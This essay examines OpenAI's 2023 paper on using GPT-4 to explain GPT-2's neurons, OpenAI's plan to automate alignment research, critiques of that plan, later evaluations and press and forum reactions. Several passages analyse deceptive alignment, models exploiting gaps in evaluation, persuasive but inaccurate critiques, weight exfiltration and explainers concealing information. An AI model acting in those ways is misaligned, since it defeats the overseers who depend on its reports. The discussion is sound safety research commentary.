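# Steven Bills's neuron-explanation work and OpenAI's plan to use AI for alignment research

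## OpenAI's plan to have AI systems do alignment research

In May 2023, Steven Bills and nine colleagues at OpenAI published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which describes how they used GPT-4, then the company's most capable language model, to write and score a short explanation of every neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. In a company post with the same title, OpenAI called this research into the inner workings of neural networks "part of the third pillar of our approach to alignment research". Three OpenAI researchers had set out that approach in August 2022, and its third pillar was the proposal that AI systems should come to do alignment research themselves. Two of the three, Jan Leike and Jeffrey Wu, also co-wrote the neuron paper. Bills has said little in public about the wider plan, and most of the public case for it comes from Leike, who became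 OpenAI's head of alignment in 2021.

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, which engineers train to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing. This training makes the model good at continuing text but doesn't make it do what people want. Alignment is the work of making an AI system act as the people responsible for it intend. Interpretability is research that tries to understand neural networks by examining their internal workings. Much of it concerns neurons, small units in the network that each output a number, called an activation, for each piece of text the network processes. For instance, one neuron in GPT-2 tends to activate on text about Canada.

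The main alignment technique in 2022, which was also used to train ChatGPT, was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers and pick the ones they prefer. A separate reward model learns to predict those preferences, and further training makes the original model more likely to give answers that the reward model rates highly. RLHF depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones.

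### Three pillars

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which Leike and Wu wrote with John Schulman, starts from that dependence. Its three pillars are training AI systems with human feedback, training AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, and training AI systems to do alignment research.

OpenAI had used RLHF to train InstructGPT, a family of models, to follow instructions. People preferred its answers to those of an ordinary model a hundred times larger. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing power that had gone into GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback. InstructGPT still failed at some simple instructions and was not always truthful, but Leike, Schulman and Wu saw a more basic limit to human feedback. People can judge most of what current models produce, but they cannot reliably find every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific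 paper, and a model trained on their judgements may learn to tell them what they like to hear. In a July 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, Leike said that developers want a system that avoids mistakes, but RLHF trains a system to avoid the mistakes that people would find, and developers cannot tell the two kinds of system apart from human feedback alone.

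OpenAI's main approach to assisted evaluation was recursive reward modelling. Developers train an assistant on a checking task that people can supervise, have people use that assistant to supervise a harder task, and repeat. The best early evidence came from a model that wrote critical comments on summaries. People who saw the comments found 50% more flaws on average, and the gain held even when other people had deliberately written plausible but wrong summaries.

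Assisted evaluation extends human supervision, but OpenAI did not claim that it could do so indefinitely. Leike, Schulman and Wu expected new alignment problems to appear as systems improved, including some that nobody had yet thought of, and they proposed that AI systems do most of the work of solving them. Those AI systems would also need to be aligned, and human feedback and assisted evaluation were OpenAI's main tools for training them and judging their work.

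### The argument for automating the research

Leike, Schulman and Wu acknowledged that nobody knew of a solution to alignment that would keep working however capable AI systems became, and they thought finding one was likely to be very difficult. They therefore set a smaller goal of building a system that makes "faster and better alignment research progress than humans can". Such a system would only have to help align its successor, which would then help align the next. Leike told Wiblin that he had no idea how to align a system vastly smarter than people, and that perhaps no human alive could work it out. He thought aligning the next generation of model, which he called GPT-N+1, was a much easier problem, and that if people could solve it, so could a machine as capable as those people.

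The plan also assumes that research is substantially easier to evaluate than to produce. If so, people can move from doing alignment research to reviewing it, and benefit from ideas they would never have had themselves.

The plan also assumes that the system doing the research can be fairly modest. It needs roughly human-level ability in the relevant fields to match human researchers, and OpenAI expected such "narrower" systems to be easier to align than general-purpose ones or ones much smarter than people. Language models looked suitable. They learn a great deal about human values from their training text, they do not pursue goals of their own "out of the box", and much of alignment research consists of writing text and code, which they can do without unrestricted internet access. The models of 2022 were not yet good enough, and the three researchers did not say when later ones would be.

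In July 2023, just after *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced an OpenAI team to carry out the plan, Leike discussed how it would work in practice on *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP. Filan asked whether the idea was to replace the alignment team one employee at a time or one type of task at a time, and Leike said it was the latter. Some of these tasks are ordinary machine-learning engineering, such as coding an experiment, running it and looking at the results, and he expected the wider field to automate them whatever OpenAI did. Others are specific to alignment, such as deciding which experiment would improve assisted evaluation or what to do next after finishing a paper. He saw his job as working out how to automate those. OpenAI had already tried GPT-4 on alignment research, and he said it was "just not very useful".

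Leike wanted machines to take over 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, because only then would research output rise by factors of a hundred or a thousand. If people still do a fraction *r* of the work, and their share limits the pace, output can grow by at most 1/*r*, which is tenfold when machines do 90% of the work, a hundredfold at 99% and a thousandfold at 99.9%. Reviewing counts as work too. If a person needs one hour to check what would have taken ten hours to produce, checking alone limits the gain to tenfold, however many machines are running. The plan therefore depends heavily on assisted evaluation, because Leike's figures require AI systems to do nearly all of the checking as well. He accepted this requirement, telling Filan that with the equivalent of millions of virtual researchers at work, nobody could look at everything and give detailed feedback.

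### Judging research and producing it

Leike defended the claim that evaluating work is easier than doing it mostly by example. He told Wiblin that it is easier to choose a good smartphone than to build one, and that an employer can tell whether staff are doing well without being able to do their jobs. Spectators can tell who won a football match. Most computer scientists believe that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find, which is the conjecture that P does not equal NP. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike extended the claim to academic research, including alignment research.

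The extension is the doubtful part. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023), a long critique of the plan, Zvi Mowshowitz found most of the examples unconvincing. P and NP concern formally stated problems with a definite test of success. In chess, judging a position and finding a good move are nearly the same skill. A research paper may take a thousand hours to produce and ten to review, but most of the thousand are spent carrying out the work and writing it up. Painting a house similarly takes twenty hours, while deciding whether the colour is right takes twenty seconds. Leike had cited a figure of 77% for how often reviewers agree on whether to accept a paper. Mowshowitz thought that number terrible, and it does mean that at least one verdict was wrong for nearly a quarter of papers.

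His strongest point is that if evaluation is easy 99% of the time, a system trying to deceive its evaluators will do so in the other 1%, so it helps little that evaluation is easier on average. Leike had left a version of this question open. Code may be easier to check than to write when the reviewer can run it, but a reviewer who suspects that the code is malicious cannot safely run it to find out.

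Filan raised a related problem, that assisted evaluation might settle into a state in which the assistant writes critiques that merely sound good, people accept them, and each round of training makes them more persuasive but no more accurate. Leike called this an important and valid concern and proposed measuring it. One method is to insert a subtle flaw into a piece of work, show a person either the original or the flawed version, with or without AI help, and count how often the person catches the flaw. The experimenter knows which version is worse, so the test doesn't need an expert to supply the right answer.

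A further test compares two uses of the same model. One copy learns to distinguish flawed work from sound work, and another writes critiques. When the first copy flags work as flawed but the second does not mention the flaw, the model has information that is not reaching the human evaluator. Leike called this difference the discriminator-critique gap, and a large gap would worry him. Filan objected that the first copy might have learned to detect only what looks like a flaw to people. Leike partly agreed and withdrew the phrase "ground truth" as a description of what the method provides.

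These experiments are sensible, and most proposals of the time offered less. But OpenAI's existing result, the 50% gain, came from summaries, where flaws are fairly definite. In alignment research, experts disagree about which directions are any good. Leike reasonably took that disagreement as a sign of a hard problem and an immature field, but it also means that the reviewers the plan relies on do not share a standard.

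### Whether a useful system would already be dangerous

Leike, Schulman and Wu raised the most serious objection themselves when they listed the limitations of OpenAI's approach. Aligning a model that can speed up alignment research, they acknowledged, might be no easier than aligning a fully general AI. The weakest model that could help might already be too dangerous to use before the alignment problem is solved. In that case, they wrote, "we won't get much help from our own systems".

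Wiblin raised the possibility that breaking out of a laboratory and doing great harm might be easier to learn than aligning AI, so that models would acquire that ability first. Leike answered that nobody knew in which order the abilities would arrive. He was "pretty optimistic" that a lot of useful work would come before the danger, and he wanted developers to measure the dangerous abilities directly, above all whether a model could copy its own weights out of the company's control. Such measurements would give warning but would not change the order, and Leike offered little reason to expect the useful abilities to come first.

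Filan raised another version of the same difficulty. An automated alignment researcher would have to be clever, creative, able to plan, and very good at thinking about how AI systems go wrong. Filan asked what problems would be left for such a system to solve by the time OpenAI had made it trustworthy. Leike did not understand the question at first and answered it piecemeal.

Leike denied that the system needs long-term goals. Researchers could give it small, self-contained tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment after a given paper, and then combine the results. Filan replied that choosing the next experiment well requires a view of the whole problem, and that this is hard to reconcile with automating 99.9% of the work. Leike responded that the instructions for each task could include the wider aims, while training would reward each step that looked good to a human judge, without waiting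 years to see whether the project succeeded. A system trained this way might be less capable than one trained on final results, but he was willing to accept that because an AI system used for in-house research does not have to compete with rival products.

Leike said that aligning superintelligence would still be left to solve. He thought extensions of existing methods could align a roughly human-level researcher, because its work would not differ wildly from what people do. A vastly smarter system would act across every kind of task, and people would want far more certainty about it than tests can give, perhaps even mathematical guarantees. The first automated researchers would work on aligning their own next version rather than superintelligence. This answers Filan if the two problems are as different as Leike believed and if extensions of existing methods can align the early systems.

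Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, doubted the second condition. The *South China Morning Post* reported his view that the plan was fundamentally flawed because the initial human-level system could cause havoc before anyone got it to work on safety. He argued that developers had to solve alignment before building human-level intelligence. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Leike said that "alignment is not binary" and that it is much easier to make a roughly human-level system aligned enough to help than to solve alignment once and for all. Leahy called this a sensible point and asked how OpenAI would make sure that the system was no more than human-level. This is a good question because language models' abilities are uneven compared with humans'. Leike himself often remarked that GPT-4 knew more facts than any person but was poor at arithmetic. His criterion was whether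 a model's skill at deception and escape stayed low while its skill at research rose, which again depends on measuring those skills.

In *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, Jeffrey Ladish feared that AI research assistants would speed up AI development in general more than alignment, and so might do more harm than good. Leike's usual answer was that machine-learning research would be automated anyway, but Ladish did not see why that made the plan fine. Leike also told Filan that far more people work on making AI capable than on making it aligned, so if both groups benefit equally, the smaller one gains more. This holds if each group receives the same amount of extra labour, but not if each becomes ten times as productive, because the ratio between them then stays the same. A company under commercial pressure also may not divide the extra labour equally.

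Most of these replies depend on being able to tell how aligned a system is. Leike told Wiblin that he worried less about making systems more aligned than about knowing precisely how aligned they were. A system that only pretends to want to help will give the same answers as one that does want to for as long as people are watching, so a judge who sees only the answers cannot tell them apart. Looking inside the network might reveal the difference. Yet the first limitation that OpenAI listed in August 2022 was that its plan underemphasised robustness and interpretability research, "two areas OpenAI is currently underinvested in", and Leike, Schulman and Wu used the same bullet point to advertise for staff. The established way of studying neurons, in which a person inspects them one at a time, was unworkable for networks with tens or hundreds of billions of weights. By the end of 2022, Leike's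 group had begun work on having a language model inspect them instead.

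## What the neuron paper automated, and how OpenAI presented it

Nick Cammarata, one of the paper's authors, had the idea of using GPT-4 to explain neurons and showed that a simple version worked. William Saunders devised the first method for scoring the explanations, and he and Jeffrey Wu led the project. OpenAI listed these roles in the paper's contributions statement.

Steven Bills, the first listed author, built the software that finds the text on which each neuron activates most strongly. He and Saunders developed the software that writes and scores explanations, and he and Dan Mossing ran many of the trials used to choose its prompts and settings. Bills also ran all the experiments with human contractors and most of those that varied the size of the models, and he prepared the open-source release. These experiments matter most for OpenAI's broader claims because they compared GPT-4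 with people and measured how results change as models grow.

### From activations to a score

The method uses language models in three roles. The subject model is the one being studied, here GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. The neurons studied number 307,200, with 6,400 in each of 48 layers. The explainer model writes an explanation of a neuron, and the simulator model uses that explanation to predict the neuron's activations. GPT-4 served as both explainer and simulator.

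Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) describe the first step in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. The software ran 60,000 random excerpts from GPT-2's training data through the model. Each excerpt was 64 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). For each neuron, the software picked the five excerpts with the highest activations and gave them to GPT-4 as a list of tokens, each with its activation rescaled to between 0 and 10. GPT-4 replied with a short description of what the neuron seemed to respond to.

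In the second step, GPT-4 saw the description and some new excerpts, but not the real activations, and predicted an activation for every token. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* that each prediction is an average of the whole numbers from 0 to 10, weighted by the probability GPT-4 gives each one. If GPT-4 puts half its probability on 8 and half on 10, the prediction is 9.

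The third step compares the predictions with the real activations. The explanation score is the correlation between the two, which is 1 when they rise and fall exactly together and about 0 when they are unrelated. Here is a made-up example, in which a neuron responds to Canada and the text is "from London Ontario near Toronto":

| | from | London | Ontario | near | Toronto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
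| Real activation | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Predicted from "places in Canada" | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Predicted from "names of large cities" | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The correlation is a fraction based on each number's difference from its row's average. The numerator is the sum of the products of the two rows' differences for each token. The denominator is the square root of the product of the two rows' summed squared differences. For "places in Canada" this gives 92/√(88 × 102), or about 0.97. For "names of large cities" it gives 42/√(88 × 108.8), or about 0.43. Both explanations correctly predict the response to Toronto, but the second predicts a strong response to London and none to Ontario. The score depends only on the pattern of the predictions, not their scale, so predictions of 0, 1, 4, 0 and 5, half the real values, would score a perfect 1.

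An explanation's score depends heavily on the choice of excerpts, because most neurons are inactive on most text and a random sample may contain almost nothing to predict. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) say in *Automated Interpretability*, their class notes on the paper, that OpenAI therefore also reported a "top-and-random" score, which mixes excerpts that activate the neuron strongly with random ones. The random excerpts lower the score of an explanation that predicts activity everywhere.

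OpenAI also had a stricter measure, ablation scoring, which replaces a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones as GPT-2 runs and measures how much GPT-2's next-token predictions change. The score is 1 − *D*(simulated)/*D*(average), where *D*(simulated) is that change and *D*(average) is the change from fixing the neuron at its average activation instead. A score of 1 means the simulated activations can replace the real ones without altering GPT-2's output, and 0 means they do no better than the average. Ablation scoring took too much computation to use widely, so OpenAI relied mostly on correlation, which it found to be a reasonable substitute. It also checked that people tended to prefer the explanations with higher scores. This check guards against descriptions that help GPT-4 predict activations but mean little to a human reader.

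### Mostly poor explanations

GPT-4 explained some neurons well. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, reproduces the example of a neuron in GPT-2's fifth layer that GPT-4 described as responding to citations, which matches the neuron's real activations. According to OpenAI, just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. The company acknowledged that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting". Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024) report in *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* that the average score was only about 0.15. Scores were lower in the deeper layers.

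GPT-4 also did worse than the human contractors. But the contractors' explanations scored poorly too, so the explainer is not the only problem. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and no short phrase describes them accurately. *NeuronScope* (2026) still lists this as a basic limitation of methods that give each neuron a single description.

OpenAI raised the scores by having GPT-4 revise its explanations. GPT-4 suggested text that might contradict an explanation, then rewrote the explanation after seeing how the neuron responded. Using stronger explainer models also raised the scores, as did training the subject model with a different activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's input into its output.

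Leo Gao tried explaining directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, instead of single neurons. He adjusted the weights to make each direction easier to explain. In one layer, these directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons, according to Atkinson and Feucht. The comparison is biased toward the directions because the procedure was built to raise that score, but it suggests that single neurons were a poor choice of unit to explain.

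### Testing the explanations that scored well

The score came from GPT-4, so a high score shows only that GPT-4's predictions matched the activations on the sampled excerpts. Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested whether the highest-scoring explanations were right in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They counted about 1,700 neurons in the released data with scores of at least 0.8, or 0.6% of the total, and chose 300 of them at random.

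Their first test was observational. For each explanation, they had another OpenAI model, GPT-3.5, list 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each into a sentence, then tested whether the neuron activated. They also searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those tokens fitted the explanation. They checked the resulting sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and removed the faulty ones.

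On average, a neuron activated on 64% of the examples that fitted its explanation (the precision), and only 50% of the examples that activated it fitted the explanation (the recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56, compared with zero when the researchers paired explanations with random neurons. The explanations were therefore informative but very often wrong. For instance, GPT-4 explained one neuron as responding to "days of the week", but the neuron activated on Wednesday and not on Thursday, and also in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

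GPT-4's score did not help identify the more accurate of the 300 explanations, as its correlation with F1 was −0.1. However, all 300 had scores between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is hard to detect over such a narrow range. The test was also stricter than OpenAI's claim. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, while OpenAI had said only that these explanations accounted for most of a neuron's strongest activations.

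Even so, they identified a real flaw in the score. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and GPT-4 explains it as responding to "2000 and 2001". The score comes from ten excerpts, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. The mistake will show up only if "2001" appears in one of the random excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance of this, so an explanation that is wrong about half of what it covers will almost always get a perfect score. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, similarly criticised simulation scoring in 2024 for favouring broad explanations. Gao had already noticed during the project that GPT-4's explanations were too broad.

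The second test intervened on GPT-2 to find out whether it uses the neurons in the way their explanations suggest. For example, GPT-2 can complete "The year after 2023 is" correctly. If a neuron represents the year, giving it the activation it had when GPT-2 read "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. Huang and colleagues designed similar tasks, such as converting units and naming capital cities, around numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. In each task they replaced the activations of whole groups of neurons, chosen by GPT-4's explanation scores, at random, or by how closely the neurons' activations tracked the concept in the test sentences.

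The neurons selected using GPT-4's scores had about as much effect as random ones. Only the neurons selected for numbers did better, and they still did far worse than neurons selected by their activations. The researchers used the test inputs to select that last group, which gave it an advantage. They also found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer, so some of the failure comes from treating neurons separately. OpenAI had already said that its explanations did not cover a neuron's effects on the rest of the network. But anyone who wants to correct a model's behaviour needs to know about those effects, and the explanations were little better than guessing for that purpose.

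A later experiment raises doubts about the scores of individual neurons. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of score to features, which are patterns of activity that a separate network extracts from many neurons. When they rephrased an explanation but kept the same test excerpts, the scores stayed fairly consistent. When they drew a new random sample of excerpts, almost none of the variation in scores reflected lasting differences between features, and the ten best-explained features in one sample were no more likely than other features to be the best in another. They used different models and shorter excerpts, so the result may not carry over exactly to GPT-2's neurons. Still, it makes a list of neurons scoring above 0.8 look less trustworthy than the average score over thousands of neurons.

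### Whether better models give better explanations

OpenAI called the approach promising because it "scales with the pace of AI development". The company wrote that "we will find better explanations" as future models become more intelligent and helpful. Bills's experiments on model size are the paper's main evidence for this. Larger explainers produced better explanations, though the gains were slow. Larger simulators made better predictions but did not reach human performance. But the scores "plummet", in Atkinson and Feucht's words, as the subject model grows.

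The claim therefore holds when the model being explained stays the same. GPT-2 will not get harder to explain, so a better explainer should describe it better. But the models that OpenAI wanted to understand were growing along with the ones that would explain them. Explanations improve overall only if the gain from better explainers is larger than the loss from explaining larger models, and a slow gain against a steep loss is not encouraging. OpenAI suggested that larger models might score worse because their later layers are harder to explain, a problem that a better explainer alone would not solve.

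Changing the prompt could also improve the results. Lee and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the cheaper GPT-3.5 on neurons drawn at random from every layer of GPT-2. With OpenAI's original prompt, GPT-4's explanations averaged 0.121 and GPT-3.5's averaged 0.096. With a simpler prompt, which showed the plain text followed by a list of the most strongly activating tokens, GPT-3.5's average rose to 0.125, while GPT-4's was nearly unchanged at 0.124. Five of the researchers also rated explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them. The new prompt raised GPT-3.5's average rating from 3.5 to 4.3 and left GPT-4's at about 4.4. Much of GPT-4's advantage with the original prompt apparently came from handling its awkward format better.

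Later research partly supports the claim. EleutherAI, using different scoring methods, found that better models wrote better explanations. Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, produced automated descriptions of neurons in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, that scored slightly higher than human ones (0.61 against 0.55). They did so largely by generating many candidate descriptions, keeping the best and training small models on the results.

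In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li, Guo and colleagues gave the explainer a model's internal activity directly instead of a list of tokens. A copy of Llama 3.1 8B that they trained to explain the original model generally matched or outperformed a version nearly nine times as large. In that setting, similarity to the model being explained mattered more than general ability. Together, these results support a weaker claim than OpenAI's. Better models help, but so far researchers have gained at least as much from better methods, which people designed.

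### The work left to researchers

Leike expected alignment research to be automated one type of task at a time. The neuron paper automated two closely related tasks: proposing what a neuron responds to and checking the proposal against data. At ten minutes per neuron, a person would need about 25 working years to do this for all of GPT-2, so nobody would otherwise have done this work. The revision procedure automated slightly more, since GPT-4 also suggested new text for testing its own explanation.

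People did the rest, from deciding to study neurons and choosing the text to designing the score and interpreting the results. They also found many of the most interesting neurons themselves, including one Bills found that responds when a pattern breaks, as in the sequence 1, 2, 3, 5. Atkinson and Feucht concluded that "the hard parts of interpretability are primarily conceptual", because researchers do not yet know which parts of a network to explain or what form an explanation should take. Huang and colleagues doubted that ordinary language was the right form. More than 30% of GPT-4's explanations contained the phrase "related to", and an explanation such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether the neuron should respond to question marks.

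OpenAI acknowledged that much work remained. It eventually wanted to find and explain circuits, which are groups of neurons and other components that together produce a complex behaviour. The 2023 method could not do this because it described only the text that activates a neuron. A neuron that activates on full stops might cause the network to capitalise the next word, or it might help count sentences, and GPT-4's explanation would be the same in both cases. OpenAI hoped that models would one day form and test hypotheses of any kind, as human interpretability researchers do.

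The long-term aim was to examine OpenAI's largest models for safety problems before and after release. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works*, the paper emphasised detecting deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during evaluation but would pursue other goals once in use. OpenAI said its techniques were still far from revealing behaviour like dishonesty.

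There are two difficulties in moving from the experiment to such an audit. In the experiment, a very capable model explained a much weaker one. An audit of the most capable model would need an explainer that people already trusted, and Bills and his co-authors hoped that "smaller trustworthy models" could help. That would reverse the experiment's arrangement, and Bills's measurements showed that scores fell both when the explainer was weaker and when the subject was larger.

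The other difficulty is that the explanations describe correlations in a sample of ordinary internet text. OpenAI warned that even a high-scoring explanation could fail on text unlike that sample. A model that behaves well whenever it might be under evaluation would show its other goals only in unusual situations, the kind such a sample is least likely to contain.

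## How the press and alignment researchers received the paper in May 2023

OpenAI wrote in its post of 9 May 2023 that it wanted "to automate the alignment research work itself". Four news reports on the paper left this out. They presented the work as an attempt to see inside a black box and differed mainly in their assessments of its success. Alignment researchers and the people who follow them closely were more interested in what the work might lead to.

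### Four news reports

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI is using GPT-4 to explain the behavior of large language models* (2023) appeared the same evening. It opened by describing an unfinished tool that would eventually help OpenAI understand which parts of a language model are responsible for its behaviour. It stressed that OpenAI could explain only about 1,000 neurons "with a high degree of confidence", which left some 306,000 to work on. The count matches OpenAI's post, but the score measures how well GPT-4's predictions fit, which is not quite the same as confidence.

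SiliconANGLE was less accurate about the purpose. It said OpenAI's researchers hoped to reduce "bias" or "toxicity". OpenAI's post never mentions toxicity. It gives biased heuristics and deception as examples of things that may be hard to detect from a model's outputs. The word "toxicity" may have come from another statement by the researchers, but it changes the point, because people can usually see toxicity by reading what a model writes. The article came closest to describing the plan at its end, where it said OpenAI was excited about the progress it had made in using language models to form and test general hypotheses, as a human researcher would. The post describes this only as something OpenAI would "ultimately" like to do.

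The Independent's *ChatGPT creators try to use artificial intelligence to explain itself* opened with the "major problems" that OpenAI had encountered. The body correctly states that GPT-4 was explaining GPT-2, but it calls them two versions of the same system, which is why the headline describes AI explaining "itself". GPT-4 was given a table of another network's activations and had no access to its own workings, and nobody had explained any neuron in GPT-4.

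In describing the results, The Independent focused on the poor quality of most explanations, which it reported accurately, and the possibility that the model uses concepts people have no names for. OpenAI had offered the second point as one reason a short description might fail, alongside the more ordinary problem of polysemantic neurons, and not as a finding. The Independent explained that people cannot inspect every part of a very large model by hand and that OpenAI wanted to automate the inspection. But it said the purpose was to find biases and false information, and did not mention alignment.

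On 10 May, Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic aim to quell concerns over how AI works* (2023) paired the paper with an announcement that Anthropic, a rival AI company, had made the day before. Anthropic had proposed a "constitution" for its chatbot Claude, written principles that the system would use to evaluate output in place of some human feedback. Axios paired them because it saw both companies as responding to criticism and trying to understand and constrain systems that remained mysterious even to their makers.

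The pairing is loose, since a constitution guides a model's behaviour without showing anything about its internal workings. But both projects gave an AI system a job that people had been doing, which Axios did not mention. Anthropic's system judged answers, and OpenAI's inspected neurons. Axios reported none of the scores, instead emphasising that a new model had analysed a far older one and warning that the approach might not help with the most advanced systems. Jeffrey Wu told Axios that there was "at least reason for hope", and added: "Ideally we would be looking forward, not backward."

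The Decoder came closest to describing OpenAI's plan. It opened by asking whether GPT-4 could help make AI safer, introduced the paper as alignment research, and gave one section a heading about OpenAI's reliance on AI assistants. It was also the only one of the four to report that the method works worse on larger models. The result it highlighted in a heading was that GPT-4 explained neurons less well than people did. Besides deceptive alignment, it mentioned goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that fits its training but makes it behave in unintended ways in new situations. Even so, it told readers that OpenAI wanted automated tools for checking models, but not that OpenAI wanted AI systems to take over alignment research as a whole.

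Short news items about a paper on neurons understandably left out OpenAI's plan to use AI for alignment research. The omission made the work look smaller than OpenAI intended, and it meant that reporters didn't scrutinize the plan. A reporter who had mentioned both could have asked how much a method that mostly failed on a model from 2019 supported the idea of automating a whole field.

Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, called the paper "fascinating" on the day it came out. He noted that OpenAI had clustered GPT-4's explanations by similarity of meaning and then asked GPT-4 to name each cluster, a detail missing from all four reports. This also automated a small part of the work of making sense of thousands of results.

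### The discussion on LessWrong

On 10 May, in *New OpenAI Paper*, ViktorThink (2023) posted OpenAI's summary on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work, and asked for comments. In one of the longest replies, a commenter called it "extremely reassuring" that OpenAI had chosen such a project. The commenter did not expect much from the method, but thought that a large and difficult project aimed at alignment made it easier to believe that OpenAI cared about alignment at all.

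The same commenter proposed a more ambitious version:

1. Divide a network into parts, which could be neurons or the paths that information takes through it.
2. Have a person analyse a few parts by hand and write down every step.
3. Give GPT-4 that written procedure, tools for data analysis and direct access to GPT-2's weights, and have it analyse all the other parts in the same way.
4. Test the interpretations, then study the results. If there are too many to study, divide up that job too and repeat the process.

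A capable person would still direct the work but would no longer have to do the low-level analysis. The commenter thought the best researchers' time was the main bottleneck, and noted that a large group of undergraduates could in theory do the same job.

The proposal could fail in two ways, according to its author. Each part of the network might need its own kind of analysis, leaving no general procedure to give GPT-4. Or a few procedures might cover the whole network, and a researcher who had worked them out would learn little more from applying them to every part. In either case GPT-4 would produce "a cute mountain of data" of no particular value. These two cases are a useful test for Leike's idea of automating research one type of task at a time, which can speed up research only if some tasks are regular enough to delegate and still produce results worth having.

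One commenter was blunter, saying only that the approach basically did not work at the time. That was fair, given OpenAI's own account of the scores, and people could agree with it and still support the project. Another participant in *New OpenAI Paper* passed on the views of two academic safety researchers, Stephen Casper and Erik Jenner, and noted that both were generally in favour of the work. Someone else suggested reversing the roles, so that people would propose explanations in an online game, as Foldit players do with protein structures, and GPT-4 would only check them. This was a sensible idea for GPT-2, since people had written better explanations than GPT-4, but the commenter doubted that it would work for networks the size of GPT-3 or larger.

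One reader raised a more technical objection, asking why a concept should correspond to a single neuron. The activations in a layer can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis for each neuron, and a concept could correspond to any direction in that space. If concepts don't lie along the axes, single neurons will be polysemantic. Someone confirmed in reply that they often are, and said it was still unclear why concepts line up with the axes as often as they do.

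Another reply gave a partial reason for studying individual neurons. Networks apply their activation function to each neuron separately, and a common one, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. If one concept adds 3 to a neuron's input and an unrelated concept subtracts 5, the total is −2, the neuron outputs 0, and the information about the first concept is lost. Keeping unrelated concepts on separate neurons can avoid this loss, so neurons are not an arbitrary choice. But this reason is weak, and Gao's results with directions, in the paper itself, were already good evidence for the objectors' view.

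One optimist predicted that GPT-6 could probably explain all of its own neurons with scores above 0.5, and hoped that researchers would understand GPT-2 through GPT-5 by then. Someone immediately replied by questioning whether every neuron has a good short explanation. That doubt applies equally to OpenAI's forecast.

Commenters in the thread also debated whether the explainer has to be more capable than the model it explains. One thought it did, and that building ever larger models to interpret other models did not look safe. An opponent argued that an explainer only has to pass some threshold of ability, because a larger network has more parts but each part need not be more complicated. In the opponent's toy example, every neuron performs a simple operation on two neurons in the layer below. A neuron in the sixth layer could then depend on 2⁶, or 64, starting values, and one in the 32nd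 layer on 2³², or more than four billion. In either case, someone who already understands the lower layers has only one simple operation left to explain.

In OpenAI's method, GPT-4 described every neuron directly from the text, however deep in the network it was, rather than building up from lower layers in this way. Describing deep neurons directly is the hard case in the toy example, so the low scores in GPT-2's deeper layers are compatible with the argument. But working upwards requires good explanations of the layers below, and GPT-4 had not produced many of those either.

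A separate post, *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide*, appeared under a title that used AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean an AI system with roughly human ability across most fields. The post's author thought automating interpretability was good for the moment, but feared that a sufficiently smart system would work out how its own thinking works and use that knowledge to improve itself very quickly. The author had taken down an earlier version after a reader warned that it might give someone the idea of having an AGI study itself, and put it back up because OpenAI was now "literally doing it". That claim was wrong for the same reason as The Independent's headline.

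In the comments, one reader argued that the paper slightly lowered the risk of catastrophe because it helped people check a system, and that the danger came from taking people out of the process. The author agreed that the work was good and needed, but did not think human involvement would be enough if self-improvement was fast. Neither discussed Leike's target of automating at least 99% of the research.

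### Whether people can trust the explainer

The Decoder noted that using a stronger model to explain a weaker one could cause problems if nobody knows whether the stronger model is trustworthy. It also quoted OpenAI's hope to rely on smaller, trusted models. Even if these could not carry out a full audit, using them for interpretability might teach researchers enough to design better audits.

Anthropic's interpretability researchers discussed the paper in two notes published on 24 May. OpenAI had thanked the team, and its member Chris Olah by name, for discussions during the project. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) called the paper a proof of concept for automating parts of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a network's mechanisms from its smallest components. The team saw this as "potentially an exciting way" to answer the common and reasonable criticism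 that such research cannot cope with large models. They also praised the paper's findings about individual neurons, but asked whether people really want an audit of AI to depend on trusting another AI.

Scoring explanations against GPT-2's actual activations gave some protection against invented explanations, which would usually predict those activations badly. It gave much less protection against an explainer that left something out, since the test excerpts might never expose the omission. Nobody had reason to suspect GPT-4 of concealing anything about GPT-2, but people auditing a dangerous model could not assume their explainer was equally honest.

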